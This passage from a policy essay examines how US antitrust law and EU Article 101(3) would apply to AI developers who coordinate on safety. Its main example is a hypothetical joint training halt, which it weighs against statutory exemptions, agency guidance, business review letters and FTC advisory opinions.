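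Supporters of clearer antitrust rules say that uncertainty already deters useful work. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, repeats Felstead's example of a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Antitrust advice may explain that choice, but neither ICLE nor Felstead shows that it does. Companies also have a commercial reason not to show a rival their next product.

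The law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes immunity in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that the threat of lawsuits already discourages dangerous products because investors avoid businesses that might owe large damages. A cartel would weaken that pressure. The argument about lawsuits is persuasive for ordinary harms but less so for a catastrophe, because a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $9 trillion of damage, so its investors have too little reason to worry about the other $8.5 trillion.

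Hanley and Rao, who also oppose the exemption, would structure safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Teachout relies more on existing institutions and would strengthen private lawsuits and whistleblower protection before adding new safety laws.

Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejected a statutory exemption but thought that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. They argued that Congress might write rules that technology soon made obsolete, while agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. They also pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". One contributor preferred direct regulation of AI, and another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law.

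Agency guidance is a sensible answer for testing, incident reports and common standards. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Guidance is less useful for the hypothetical halt, because agencies can explain how they read *Professional Engineers* but cannot overrule it.

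### How to get an answer in advance

Before the contract takes effect, the four developers could describe the halt to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department would usually give one of three answers: it does not presently intend to sue, it will sue, or it declines to say. Felstead suggests that fear of the third answer may be one reason why AI developers have not asked. They would have disclosed their plan and drawn attention to it without learning whether the department would sue.

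Even a favourable letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue for triple damages. It therefore gives much less protection than the exemptions the Commission used to grant.

A letter could still improve the agreement. Singh recommends one for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to a powerful model so they could repair security flaws. The department could limit what the members share and how long the exclusivity lasts, and examine whether the security reasons are genuine. For a halt, it could insist that the auditor keep each developer's training plans from the others, and that the halt end if an outsider caught up.

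The FTC can issue advisory opinions, which have similar limits. Its chair distrusts requests for exemptions, but an opinion on a narrow plan would grant less than an exemption. Both procedures often take months, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, so the developers might wait as long for an answer as they intended to halt. The agencies can move faster if they want to, as their seven-day reviews during the pandemic showed.

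General guidance may arrive sooner than an individual answer, or at least cover more companies. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, dissented from the withdrawal. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

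The old guidelines contained "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, asks the agencies to restore such protection. The hypothetical halt would almost certainly have fallen outside both zones, because its members account for most frontier AI development and are agreeing to do less research.

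Other submissions also focus on cooperation that produces something. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, asks for greater certainty about joint research, data-centre infrastructure, safety testing and standards, and some kinds of information sharing. Its list does not include an agreement to train less. Felstead wants the new guidelines to state when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason. That would help the developers negotiate with the agencies, but a judge could still apply the per se rule.

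In Europe, the developers could ask the Commission for informal guidance, which it offers on new or unresolved legal questions, and a halt on AI training would be new. But the Commission can refuse to answer, and its guidance does not bind national courts. The Commission would also need evidence on all four conditions of Article 101(3), including the reduction in risk, which the developers would find hard to measure. They would have a better chance with a specific request, such as permission to delay training for six weeks after an auditor had found the same dangerous behaviour in several of their models.
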